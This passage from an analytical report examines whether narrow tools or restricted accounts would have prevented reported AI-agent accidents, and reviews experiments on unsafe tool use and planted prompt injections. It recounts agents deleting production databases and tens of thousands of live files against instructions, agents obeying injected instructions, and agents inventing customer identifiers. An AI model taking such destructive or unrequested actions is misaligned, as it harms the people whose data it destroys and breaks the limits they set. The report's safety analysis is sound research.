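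The assigned task at that point was deletion, so a tool set fitted to it would have included some way to delete. A `terraform_destroy()` tool would still have destroyed the platform, even though it takes no parameters and looks about as narrow as a tool can be. A `delete_resource(id)` tool that accepted only resources created that evening would have prevented the loss, but few developers would write a tool for cleaning up a failed deployment before one had failed.

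A careful developer would more likely have let the agent write the infrastructure description and run `terraform plan`, which lists the proposed changes without making them. A person would then have made the changes. That would have ruled out automatic deployment as well as automatic cleanup, which was much of what Grigorev wanted from the agent. He has since accepted this limitation. His agents no longer run Terraform commands, and he performs every destructive action himself.

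This arrangement might not have saved the database, because he had read the agent's proposal to run `terraform destroy` and seen nothing wrong with it, even though, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he knows Terraform well enough to teach it in his courses.

Separate AWS accounts would have protected the course database more dependably. Against the agent's advice, Grigorev had added the new site to the course platform's existing setup to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. If the new site had been in its own account and the agent had held credentials only for that account, `terraform destroy` could not have deleted the database, whichever state file it used.

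### A comparison that emptied a database

In late July 2026, an agent emptied a live database with `prisma migrate diff`. Unlike `terraform destroy`, the command sounds harmless, as if it only compares things.

The fullest account is in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). A developer was reworking a personal website whose database was hosted on Supabase. He connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the content and the schema (the structure of the tables). The agent used Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases from code.

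Prisma works out what a database should look like by replaying its migrations, the recorded changes to its structure, in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. According to Prisma, the toolkit wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address.

The reset affected all 22 tables. The developer lost data including users, their reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the outdated migration files didn't include them. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, he later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

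A tool set for repairing the schema would have needed a way to plan a migration, so it might well have contained the harmful operation. The outcome would have depended on who supplied the shadow database's address. The model could have made the same mistake with `plan_migration(shadow_url)`. If the tool had instead been `plan_migration()`, its code would always have used the same test database, so the model could not have supplied a wrong address. A careful developer could easily have chosen the second version without foreseeing this accident, because the agent doesn't need to choose the address. The developer could still have configured the tool with the wrong address, but would have had to get it right only once.

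Narrower tools would have taken more flexibility from this developer than from PocketOS, because his agent was also writing and running temporary scripts as it worked. To replace those scripts, he would have had to write a tool for each kind of repair he wanted. Or he could have let the agent work freely on a copy of the database and applied the finished changes himself.

Prisma's documentation had warned against using the same address for both databases, but the warning, like a rule in a prompt, could not stop anyone from doing so. Prisma's newer design, which the company promotes in its post about the accident, has no shadow database to wipe. The worst a `db update` command can do is move the database toward the structure the developer has declared. This protects both people and agents that paste an address into the wrong field.

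### Junctions and the 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software that analyzed historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The last required the agent to replace an old test copy of the software with a new one.

The old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but points to another folder, in this case to the developer's live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent deleted the old copy with its own Python script, which it had designed not to follow symbolic links. Symbolic links also point to other files or folders, but Windows treats junctions as a different kind of object, so the script followed the junctions into the live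 files and kept deleting.

In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, 48,218 of them live. It also deleted the history stored in the project's local Git repository, which a developer would normally use to restore lost files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents.

Deleting the old test copy was part of the job, so a set of narrow tools designed for it would have included something like `delete_folder(path)`. A sensible developer would have made the tool reject any path outside the test area, but this path was inside it and would have passed the check. The result would then have depended on how the tool handled junctions, which experienced programmers have got wrong.

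Python's standard function for deleting a folder, `shutil.rmtree`, once followed junctions too. Sun (2021), in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*, confirmed that Python's developers had since added code to treat junctions like symbolic links. R0b0t1 (2021), in *os.walk and other directory traversal does not handle recursive mounts on Windows*, reported a problem with `os.walk`, a standard function that goes through a folder and everything beneath it. The maintainers closed the report as a duplicate of "os.walk always follows Windows junctions". Gradle, a program for building software, had a similar fault with symbolic links. In *Project.delete and Windows 10 fall edition*, a user found that its delete operation emptied linked folders on Windows, even though it was set not to follow links by default.

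A `delete_folder` tool built on the corrected `rmtree` would probably have left the live files intact, while one built on `os.walk` might have deleted them. The two tools could have the same name and parameter, so neither the model nor anyone reading the tool list could have told them apart. Still, a fault in a shared tool has to be fixed only once, while an agent that writes a new script for each cleanup can repeat the mistake every time.

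Narrow tools offer a clearer benefit for another kind of deletion accident, caused by misplaced quotation marks. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user reports that the agent tried to delete one folder but misquoted its path, so Windows tried to delete everything from the root of the drive. *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash* describes a similar error that wiped a user's desktop and other personal files. A `delete_folder` tool receives the path as a single value, so the model doesn't have to quote it. Such a tool would have prevented both accidents, provided its code didn't insert the path into a shell command.

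With a safe delete tool, the agent in the junction case could still have done almost all of its useful work for the developer. The tool might not have protected the live files, though, because the agent also had to repair and test software, and any script it ran to do so could have deleted folders too. To protect the live files from every script, the developer would have had to run the agent under an account without permission to delete them.

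### A narrow call with no limit on its effect

The PocketOS accident is the kind we would expect if the argument for narrow tools is right. It is the only one of the four cases in which the assigned task clearly didn't require the harmful operation. The shell and the stray token gave the agent access to everything the Railway account could do, and the agent used that access to carry out the operation.

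Yet `volumeDelete` was about as narrow as `cancel_order`. It performed one operation on one volume and took one parameter. It lacked three of the five restrictions that `cancel_order` enforces: it could delete any volume the token could reach, it didn't check whether the volume was in use, and nobody could undo the deletion through the API. If Crane had asked an agent to tidy up old volumes and given it a `delete_volume` tool that passed the call to `volumeDelete`, the same wrong guess could have destroyed the database.

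He could therefore have prevented the accident by keeping the operation away from the agent, and Railway could have prevented most of the harm by limiting the operation's effect. In the junction case, only a limit on the effect would have helped, because the agent needed to delete a folder. The Terraform and Prisma cases are closer to the junction case than to PocketOS, because in both the agent had a legitimate reason to use some version of the operation. The result would have depended on the details of the tool.

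Narrower tools would therefore have helped more in some cases than in others. They would have prevented the PocketOS accident if they had replaced the shell, and very likely the Prisma accident if the developer had fixed the shadow database's address. They would have helped Grigorev only if he had kept `terraform destroy` out of the tool set and recognized the danger when he took over the cleanup. In the junction case, the outcome would have depended on whether the tool correctly handled a detail of Windows that many tool authors don't know.

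More restricted accounts could have prevented all four accidents without any new tools. PocketOS's agent would have needed a staging credential and no access to any other token, and Grigorev's agent would have needed a separate AWS account. The other two would have needed a copy of the database and an account that couldn't delete live files. The cases therefore support least privilege in general, but give little reason to prefer narrow tools to narrow accounts.

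### How much weight the accidents can bear

Each case rests mainly on the word of the person who lost the data. Crane's account has the best support. Railway confirmed the deletion, and in ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* he shows an interviewer the agent's rules, the token and the session log. The Prisma and junction stories come from Reddit posts, and the junction post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, an early report of that case, has "allegedly" in its headline. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* and the Czech account are also based on the developer's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

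Railway, Prisma and ServiceNow each discuss an accident on a page that also promotes one of their own products as part of the remedy.

The agents' own explanations are weak evidence too. Crane published a "confession" in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether this text came from the original session, and cautioned that a model can write a fluent explanation that has no causal connection to what happened. A session log or the text of a command is more reliable, and can show which operation did the harm and through what interface, but not why the model chose it.

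Dramatic losses also attract more attention than dull ones. ServiceNow counts more than 50 million views for the PocketOS story. An agent that entered 300 wrong prices, which it could do through a narrow `set_price` tool, would probably attract far fewer. A collection of famous accidents will therefore contain many deletions, even if agents more often make other mistakes.

The four cases show that an agent can come close to its worst-case damage by mistake, without an attacker, but not how often that happens, because none of the accounts includes a count of comparable jobs that ended without trouble. If agents with shells had done 10,000 such jobs in the same period, four disasters would be a rate of one in 2,500, which would alarm most companies. If they had done ten million, the rate would be one in 2.5 million, which many companies would accept.

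There is also no good comparison group. Few coding agents work without a shell, and agents that have only narrow tools usually do other jobs, such as customer support, where there may be less to destroy. If those agents have fewer accidents, the reason could be the tools or the work. Prevented accidents are also hard to count, because when a tool rejects a dangerous call, the rejection is recorded in a log that nobody publishes.

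We also can't tell from the reports what would have happened if a person had done the work. Grigorev calls the accident his own fault, and he might have run `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file himself. A tool that limits what an agent can delete doesn't stop the database's owner from deleting it by mistake, because the owner usually has a shell too.

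## What do experiments show about tool choice and unsafe actions?

The accidents have no comparison group, but an experiment can include one. The ideal experiment would run the same model on the same tasks, once with a shell and once with narrow tools, and count the destructive actions in each case. None of the six studies from 2025 and 2026 that bear on the question does exactly that. One compares a shell with a set of tools but counts all unrequested changes, not just destructive ones. The other five don't compare a shell with anything narrower.

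### Changes nobody asked for

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this question. It reports experiments with agents on three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software projects and ERPNext for company records. An appendix audits every request that would have changed data on a platform.

The audit covers a terminal agent, which had a shell, and a tool-use agent, which had a ready-made set of MCP tools. Both attempted the same tasks with the same four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), which gave 2,911 terminal runs and 2,914 tool-use runs. The audit excludes a third agent, which used a web browser, because a click that submits a form looks the same in its logs as one that opens a menu.

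The benchmark's scores don show whether tool choice affects unsafe actions, because its validators, the programs that mark each task, check only that the requested result exists at the end. An agent that creates the right record and also changes an unrelated one still passes.

| | Terminal agent | Tool-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one write | 73.0% | 47.4% |
| Writes per task | 3.30 | 1.23 |
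| Writes the platform refused | 31% | 2% |
| Duplicates, on tasks that asked for one record | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Tasks that asked only for information but led to a write | 9 of 465 | 2 of 466 |

The terminal agent wrote more often mainly because it retried failed requests. Bechard and colleagues conclude that unintended writes are rare for both agents, and the last two rows support that conclusion. The validators passed one of the two runs that created a duplicate. In the clearest case of an unrequested write, the task was to read a token for a GitLab news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace the token instead.

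The tool-use agent made fewer unrequested writes and fewer duplicate records, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. If both agents were equally prone to unrequested writes, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 about one time in 15. The tool-use agent also completed only 2% of the tasks in the duplicate test, so it may have had fewer chances to create a second record.

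Not all of the tool-use agent's tools were narrow. Its seven tools for ERPNext could read, create or update almost any kind of record. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent got around the limits of its tools by using one of them to run its own code on the server. That code ran with all the rights of the agent's account, so the worst-case damage on ServiceNow was probably similar for both agents, even though the tool-use agent had 83 separate tools and no shell.

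The audit covers requests and replies, not the data left on the platform afterward. It doesn't grade changes by severity, so a stray comment would count as much as a deleted project. Bechard and colleagues say that a proper measurement needs validators that check that no unrequested changes were made.

The experiment would also need many more tasks. Researchers would need about 800 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 9 in 465 versus 2 in 466 at the 5% significance level. Destructive actions are presumably rarer. If agents took them in one in 1,000 tasks with a shell and one in 5,000 with narrow tools, the experiment would need about 15,000 tasks per agent.

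### Unsafe behavior by tool

Unsafe actions are easier to measure when they happen more often, and researchers can raise the rate by building tasks that tempt the agent to act unsafely. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 356 such tasks in *OpenAgentSafety*. The agents worked in a sandbox with a real shell, a file system, a Python interpreter, a web browser and a messaging tool for talking to simulated colleagues and customers. In some tasks the user had harmful aims, in others a colleague did, and in the rest the situation itself created the risk.

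Between 35% and 49% of runs failed before they reached the dangerous point. Among the rest, a judge model, GPT-4.1, rated 49% unsafe for Claude Sonnet 4, the safest model, and 73% for o3-mini, the least safe. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also break the results down by the tool a task involved:

- For the browser, unsafe rates ranged from 59% to 75% across models.
- For messaging, they ranged from 45% to 70%.
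- For files and code execution, o3-mini reached 73.8% and GPT-4o 71.8%, while GPT-5 and the Claude models had significantly lower rates.

The tasks differed from tool to tool, so the differences between these rates may not come from the tools themselves. The browser had a higher rate than the shell, and the messaging tool's rate was close to both, but the browser tasks may have been harder. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that long web pages and login problems distracted the agents from the danger.

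The rates also measure only how often an agent did something unsafe, so they are a poor guide to worst-case damage. In one messaging task, agents gave large discounts to customers who weren't entitled to them. In another task, most models ran a malicious script without reading it, and the script deleted files. Each counts as one unsafe run, although losing an order database would hurt a shop far more than giving away a discount.

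These rates are probably also too low. Two people reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs and rated 72% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 rated only 36% unsafe. However, the rates describe models from 2024 and 2025 that developers have since replaced. The messaging result is still a useful warning, because a persuasive stranger could do a lot of harm through a tool that can only send messages.

### When a model that knows the rule can act

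Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used a simulated bank to test whether a model that can explain a rule will also follow it. The rules allowed at most $1,000 per transfer and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. The models received the same requests and rules under three conditions. In one, they could only reply in text. In the other two, they also had a tool for transferring money and another for writing to a log. The bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them through in one of these two conditions, and blocked them in the other.

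The experiment tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, on five kinds of request, with 50 of each per condition and 1,500 runs in total. The table shows how often each model broke the rules, or tried to, when it had the tools.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as something else, such as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
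| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Claims an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave an answer that broke the rules. The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but its results show that Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of answers, depending on the kind of request. For emergencies, Mistral's rate was 18% both with and without tools.

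The contrast is still large in most rows, but the comparison is uneven because a text-only model can break a rule only through what it says, while a model with tools can break it by acting. The requests also seem to have invited violations. In the paper's worked example, the user asks for a $2,000 transfer and states the $1,000 limit in the same message. An agent that makes the transfer is following its user over its rules, which is a different failure from deleting a database nobody mentioned.

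For requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of runs at the bank that blocked them and completed them in 41% of runs at the bank that allowed them. Yu and colleagues emphasize this gap and rightly argue that counting only completed violations hides how often the model tries. But the gap doesn't show how many violations the block prevented, because the two figures come from different banks.

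These experiments varied whether the model had the transfer tool and whether code enforced the limit. The tool was already restricted to one operation, so the results don't compare a shell with a narrow tool. When the bank blocked forbidden transfers, no single call could exceed the $1,000 limit, however often the model tried. A written rule gave no such protection, which supports putting limits in the tool's code rather than in the prompt. Some agents also defeated the limit's purpose while technically complying with it.

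### Showing the agent fewer tools

Two studies kept every tool narrow and varied how many the agent could use. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested a simulation of a system that gives an agent only the tools for its current role. They work for Skilder, which developed the system.

In the most relevant scenario, an agent first handles an ordinary support request. The user then presses it to delete some staging users, claiming that a manager has verbally approved this. Six models ran through the scenario ten times under each arrangement. A run counted as safe if the agent deleted nothing and either refused the request or passed it to someone else.

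When every tool was in one list, 58% of the 60 runs were safe. When the agent had only the support role's tools, all 60 were safe, but the setup partly guaranteed this because the agent could not reach the deletion tool. The 58% figure is more informative, since it suggests that models often mishandle a pushy request when they have the tools to carry it out. A run also failed if the agent left the users alone but never clearly refused, so the share of runs that deleted users may be lower than 42%.

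Splitting the work among several specialist agents made 95% of runs safe, even though the deletion tool was still reachable through one of them, so removing the tool wasn't the only thing that helped. But with role-limited tools, two of the models, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, often failed to complete the extra steps needed to unlock a role, so they never got to use its tools.

Iyer and Babu, whose June 2026 method hides risky tools until the software has a trusted record of authorization, go further and choose the visible tools anew at each step. A developer first describes each tool by the facts it needs and the facts it produces. For example, `read_email` needs a search result and produces the text of a message. The software then does the following:

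1. It finds the route to the goal with the lowest score, counting both the number of steps and the risk of the tools.
2. It takes the tools on that route that could run next.
3. It removes any medium-risk or high-risk tool that lacks authorization.
4. If nothing is left, it shows the safest tool that could obtain the missing authorization. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for help.

Answering Dana's email about the budget takes four steps (search, read, draft and send), and `send_email` appears only at the last one.

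Iyer and Babu compared their method with simpler ones on 182 tasks, using 100 tools for email, calendars and files. For 80 of the tasks, they planted instructions in the material the agent read, in three wordings. The agent in the main test was a simple program that always obeyed a planted instruction if it could see the tool the instruction called for. In the table, λ is the risk penalty in the route's score.

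| Tools the agent can see | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions that worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| All that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| The next on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Iyer and Babu's method, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Iyer and Babu's method, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

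The software completed more tasks when the risk penalty, λ, was higher. No planted instruction worked at any of the penalties tested, because step 3 removes unauthorized tools whatever the value of λ. The penalty affects only the choice of route. At 0.5, a high-risk tool counts as much as two extra steps, so on about 20 of the 182 tasks the software chose a short, risky route, then hid the tool that route depended on and got stuck. At 1 or above, it planned the longer route through authorization from the start and completed every task.

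When λ is high enough, the method improves safety with almost no measured loss of task success. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because even an agent that saw all 100 tools completed every task. Since every method can score 100% on the benchmark, it is a weak test of lost capability. Iyer and Babu also wrote the tasks, risk labels and planted instructions themselves, and they acknowledge that they haven't tried the method on anyone else's benchmark.

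Iyer and Babu repeated the 80 tasks with seven real models. When the agent was shown the next tool on the shortest route, the planted tool was visible in 25% of trials, and every model called it in all of them. With the new method, no model made the planted call. The setup may partly explain the uniform 25%, because Iyer and Babu required the models to choose a tool at each step wherever the service allowed it, so a model shown only a dangerous tool had little room to decline. The new method also used about 17% more tokens, the units of text a model processes.

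The tools tested did not include a shell. Under Iyer and Babu's rules, a shell would presumably count as high-risk and stay hidden until somebody authorized it. After that, the method would not limit which commands the agent could run.

### Breaking policy with structured tools

An agent with structured tools can also finish a task correctly while breaking the company's rules. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax* using τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Its retail half resembles the shop and even has a tool called `cancel_pending_order`. The agents had to confirm the customer's identity and get explicit consent before making changes, and they weren't allowed to invent details such as a customer's ID.

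On the benchmark, a task counts as a success if the database ends up in the right state. Sah and colleagues also tested whether the agent had kept to the rules throughout. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one arrangement, the agent's calls ran immediately. In another, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed call against the policy before it ran. The table shows the results without and with this checking.

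| Model and tasks | All successes | Successes that kept to the rules | Tokens used with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

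Without checking, GPT-OSS-20B broke a rule in every task it completed. These models failed most of their tasks, and larger ones may behave better. But the result shows that a correct database doesn't prove the agent followed the rules.

Checking did little to reduce the share of tasks completed. The largest drop, 3.4 percentage points, is within the measurement uncertainty. Agents seldom succeeded after the checker rejected a call, as Sah and colleagues emphasize, but they seldom succeeded without a rejection either. In the arrangements with a checker, runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with rejections but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time. Computation at least doubled, though part of the increase went to planning.

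Checking improved compliance very little. Sah and colleagues report that the checker caught 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals in the retail tasks, yet almost every completed task still broke a rule. The usual violation was making up identifying details the customer had never given. The checker was unlikely to catch this because its instructions were to approve every customer lookup. It also let a call run after three rejections, although this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked runs.

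A checker that is itself a model, and that eventually lets an unsafe action through, doesn't limit the worst-case damage. Sah and colleagues propose replacing part of the checker with code that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't already received from a tool, but they didn't test this. The shop's `cancel_order` is stricter, because the model never supplies the customer's identity.

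## How much can an agent no longer do with narrow tools?

Destructive actions are rare, so experiments have struggled to show whether narrow tools prevent them. Finished tasks are much easier to count, so researchers have tested more directly whether narrow tools reduce what an agent can do. Bechard and colleagues ran the largest test, and their audit found few unrequested changes from either kind of agent. Agents with ready-made MCP tools completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, and agents with a shell completed 73% to 79%. But most of that gap arose because the MCP agents lacked certain tools, and a single generic tool closed nearly all of it without a shell.

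### 729 office tasks

The tasks were ordinary office work, such as ordering a laptop or reporting an incident on ServiceNow, inviting a colleague to a project on GitLab, or creating an invoice on ERPNext. The agent received each request in plain language, with no link to the right page or record. The researchers' software reset the platform before every task. When the task was a question, the validators checked the agent's answer.

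The terminal agent had a shell and login details but no documentation, and the tool-use agent had one open-source MCP server for each platform. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed and the mean cost per task of running the model. It includes the web agent, which the audit left out.

| Model | Tool-use agent | Terminal agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 72.2%, $3.29 |
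| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.9%, $3.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 73.4%, $0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 68.9%, $0.69 |

The terminal agent leads the tool-use agent by 35 to 40 percentage points with every model. That gap is too large to be explained by chance. Bechard and colleagues ran two of the model and platform combinations three times each, and the success rates had a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points.

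Across all 729 tasks, the tool-use agent was the cheapest only with the two Claude models, although the paper describes it as consistently the cheapest. Including the cost of failed attempts, the tool-use agent with Sonnet spent about $1.55 for each task it completed, while the terminal agent spent about $0.77. With Opus, the costs were nearly equal, at $1.48 for the tool-use agent and $1.55 for the terminal agent.

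The tool-use agent was also less dependable. The ServiceNow tasks come in 33 types with ten versions each, such as ten different incident reports. The tool-use agent didn't complete all ten versions of any type with any model. The terminal agent completed all ten for 41% of types with Opus but only 9% with Sonnet, so a company would still have to check its work.

### Why seven tools beat 83

The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools and the ERPNext server seven, yet the tool-use agent did far better on ERPNext. Part of the reason is coverage, the share of tasks that an agent's tools make possible. Bechard and colleagues kept only the task types that all three agents could in principle complete. Most of the ones they dropped were task types the server had no tool for.

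| Platform | Tools | Tasks all three agents could do | Tool-use agent's success | Terminal agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 120 of 330 (36%) | 11.5–18.5% | 73.6–79.1% |
| GitLab | 81 | 127 of 192 (66%) | 45.2–48.9% | 71.3–80.2% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 197 of 207 (95%) | 55.6–68.9% | 67.6–76.8% |

Employees order equipment through ServiceNow's catalog, and 90 of the tasks ask the agent to place an order. The server's eleven catalog tools can list products, edit them and move them between categories, but none can place an order. In one run, the agent had to order an iPad Pro. It found the product but couldn't order it, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed the task. No model completed any of the 90 tasks with these tools, while the terminal agent completed 96% of them on average.

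The server also has no tools for dashboards, hardware records or problem reports. It has 27 tools for managing agile projects and workflows, but none of the tasks required them. The server seems designed for administrators rather than for employees who need a laptop.

An agent does most of its work in ERPNext with three of the seven tools: `get_documents`, `create_document` and `update_document`. Each works on any type of record, so `create_document` can create an invoice, an employee or a project. Two other tools look up which record types exist and which fields they have. The only tasks these generic tools made impossible were the ten that asked the agent to delete something.

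On the 126 ERPNext tasks that asked for a new record, the tool-use agent averaged 64.9% and the terminal agent 64.1%, so the shell gave no advantage once a tool accepted any kind of record. ERPNext wasn't simply an easier platform, since the terminal agent had its lowest success rate there with all four models.

The number of tools alone explains little. GitLab's server had almost as many tools as ServiceNow's, but the agent using it succeeded about three times as often.

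### Missing tools and missing fields

The 83 tools could have failed because the right tool didn't exist or because it existed but did too little. Appendix C.1 of the study separates these causes by comparing the three agents on only the 444 tasks that all of them could do.

| Model | Tool-use agent | Terminal agent | Gap on these tasks | Gap on all 729 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 72.7% | 21.1 points | 39.8 points |
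| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.0% | 78.8% | 18.8 points | 39.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 75.2% | 15.3 points | 34.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 78.3% | 21.5 points | 40.4 points |

Based on the percentages, with Sonnet the terminal agent completed about 290 more tasks than the tool-use agent. About 196 of those, or 68%, came from the 285 tasks that Appendix C.1 leaves out. For the other models, the share is between 68% and 73%. Missing tools therefore account for roughly 70% of the gap.

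The rest comes from tools that exist but are too rigid. Bechard and colleagues give the example of a `create_incident` tool that accepts a handful of fields when ServiceNow itself accepts dozens. The agent can't fill in the other fields, even if the task requires them. The server had tools for 30 of the 50 tasks that asked for a new record on ServiceNow, but the agent completed only one of the 50 on average. It had similar trouble filtering and sorting lists, because the tools supported only some kinds of query.

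Most of this rigidity was in the ServiceNow server. On the ServiceNow tasks that its tools covered, the tool-use agent trailed the terminal agent by 48 to 55 points, compared with 4 to 13 points on GitLab and 3 to 8 on ERPNext. ServiceNow supplied only 120 of the 444 tasks but accounted for about two-thirds or more of the remaining gap.

### One generic tool in place of a shell

The terminal agent had two advantages over the tool-use agent. It could send any request to the platform, and it had a whole computer to work with. Appendix C.2 tests the first without the second. Bechard and colleagues built an agent with a single tool:

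```
api_call(method, path, body, query)
```

The model chooses the kind of request, the address within the platform and the data to send. The tool's code adds the login credentials and returns the platform's reply. The agent has no shell, files or documentation. Bechard and colleagues tested this agent on all 729 tasks with the two Claude models.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
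| Ready-made tools | 32.9%, $0.51 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| One generic API tool | 73.5%, $0.15 | 79.2%, $0.25 |
| Shell | 72.7%, $0.56 | 78.7%, $1.22 |

The generic tool and the shell differ by less than one point, which is well within chance. On this benchmark, almost all of the agent's gain came from being free to send any request, and the shell itself added nothing measurable. In Sonnet's ServiceNow runs, 97.3% of the terminal agent's tool calls were `curl` commands to the platform. This helps explain the result, because `api_call` can send web requests too.

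The generic tool also avoids the shell's quoting problems. In its iPad run, the terminal agent kept getting the quotation marks wrong when it put data on the command line, until it wrote the data to a temporary file instead.

Replacing the shell with `api_call` also reduces the worst-case damage without lowering the success rate on tasks like these. The agent can no longer delete files on the machine, search them for a stray password or contact other services. But it can still do anything on the platform that its account permits. If PocketOS's agent had only had an `api_call` tool for Railway with the same token, it could have sent the same `volumeDelete` request. The generic tool restores the capability that narrow tools remove because it doesn't limit which operations the agent can perform.

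Bechard and colleagues expect a shell's advantages over `api_call` to matter more in larger tasks, but they didn't measure this. Most of their tasks take only a few requests on one platform. An agent with a shell can save a large reply to disk and search it there, while an agent with only `api_call` must read the whole reply into the model's context. A short script can update dozens of records in one tool call, while `api_call` needs a call for each. The shell can also handle file uploads and other kinds of request that `api_call` doesn't support.

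A shell doesn't guarantee full coverage either. Ten ServiceNow tasks ask an administrator's agent to act as another user, and the terminal agent failed all ten with every model. ServiceNow returned a success response, but the change depended on cookies in a browser session that the agent didn't have. An agent could in principle capture and resend those cookies, but none figured this out. The web agent clicked on the user menu and succeeded 95% of the time.

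### Tools that nobody fitted to the work

Bechard and colleagues ran widely used open-source servers without changing their tool sets, because they wanted to test what a company would get if it installed one. They acknowledge that a server with every field "could narrow the gap further".

Some of the missing tools would have been easy to supply. The GitLab server has 26 more tools, including those for milestones, that stay hidden until somebody changes a setting. Bechard and colleagues kept the default settings, so the tool-use agent couldn't create a milestone. On the ServiceNow server, eleven of the 93 tools in the default list have no code behind them.

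Adding one tool, `order_item`, with parameters for the product and its options, could have raised the agent's success rate across the whole benchmark by about 12 points. This estimate assumes that the agent would have used the tool as successfully as the terminal agent placed its orders, and so completed about 86 more tasks. Placing an order is an ordinary request for a catalog, though the tool would have to handle the different options of the nine products.

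Bechard and colleagues conclude that general interfaces beat hand-engineered structure. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they compared a shell with tools that nobody had engineered for these tasks. They adapted the ServiceNow and GitLab tasks from earlier benchmarks for web agents, and the MCP servers' developers presumably built their tools without either benchmark in mind.

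A benchmark with ten versions of every ServiceNow task type also gives rare and common requests equal weight. In real use, a few types of request usually make up most of the total. If 95 of every 100 customers who contacted the shop wanted to cancel an order, change an address, track a parcel or return something, four tools would be enough for those 95. The other five might each want something different, and a developer could write 20 more tools without covering every such request.

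Weaker models lose less when they are limited to ready-made tools. Appendix C.3 repeats the comparison with two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The terminal agent completed 46.1% of the tasks with Gemma and 54.5% with Qwen, while the tool-use agent completed 23.4% and 31.9%. The gap was about 23 points for both models, compared with 40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tool-use agent's completion rate fell less than the terminal agent's when the model was weaker, presumably because a model using tools with named parameters doesn't have to work out which requests the platform accepts. Still, the smaller models also did better with a shell on all three platforms.

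### Vercel's data agent

People often cite Vercel's December 2025 post *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* as evidence for giving agents a shell. Vercel runs a cloud platform for web applications. Its agent d0 answers staff questions about company data by writing SQL. The first version had many specialized tools for finding tables, planning queries and checking syntax. Vercel removed most of them and let the agent explore the data's documentation with ordinary shell commands.

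| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mean time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Mean tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |

Vercel's summary gives success rates of 80% for the old version and 100% for the new one, but that is a difference of one query out of five. The speed difference is more convincing, although the same query inflates it. The old version ran for 724 seconds before failing, and the new one solved it in 141. On the other four queries, the mean times were about 163 and 62 seconds, so the new version was still more than twice as fast.

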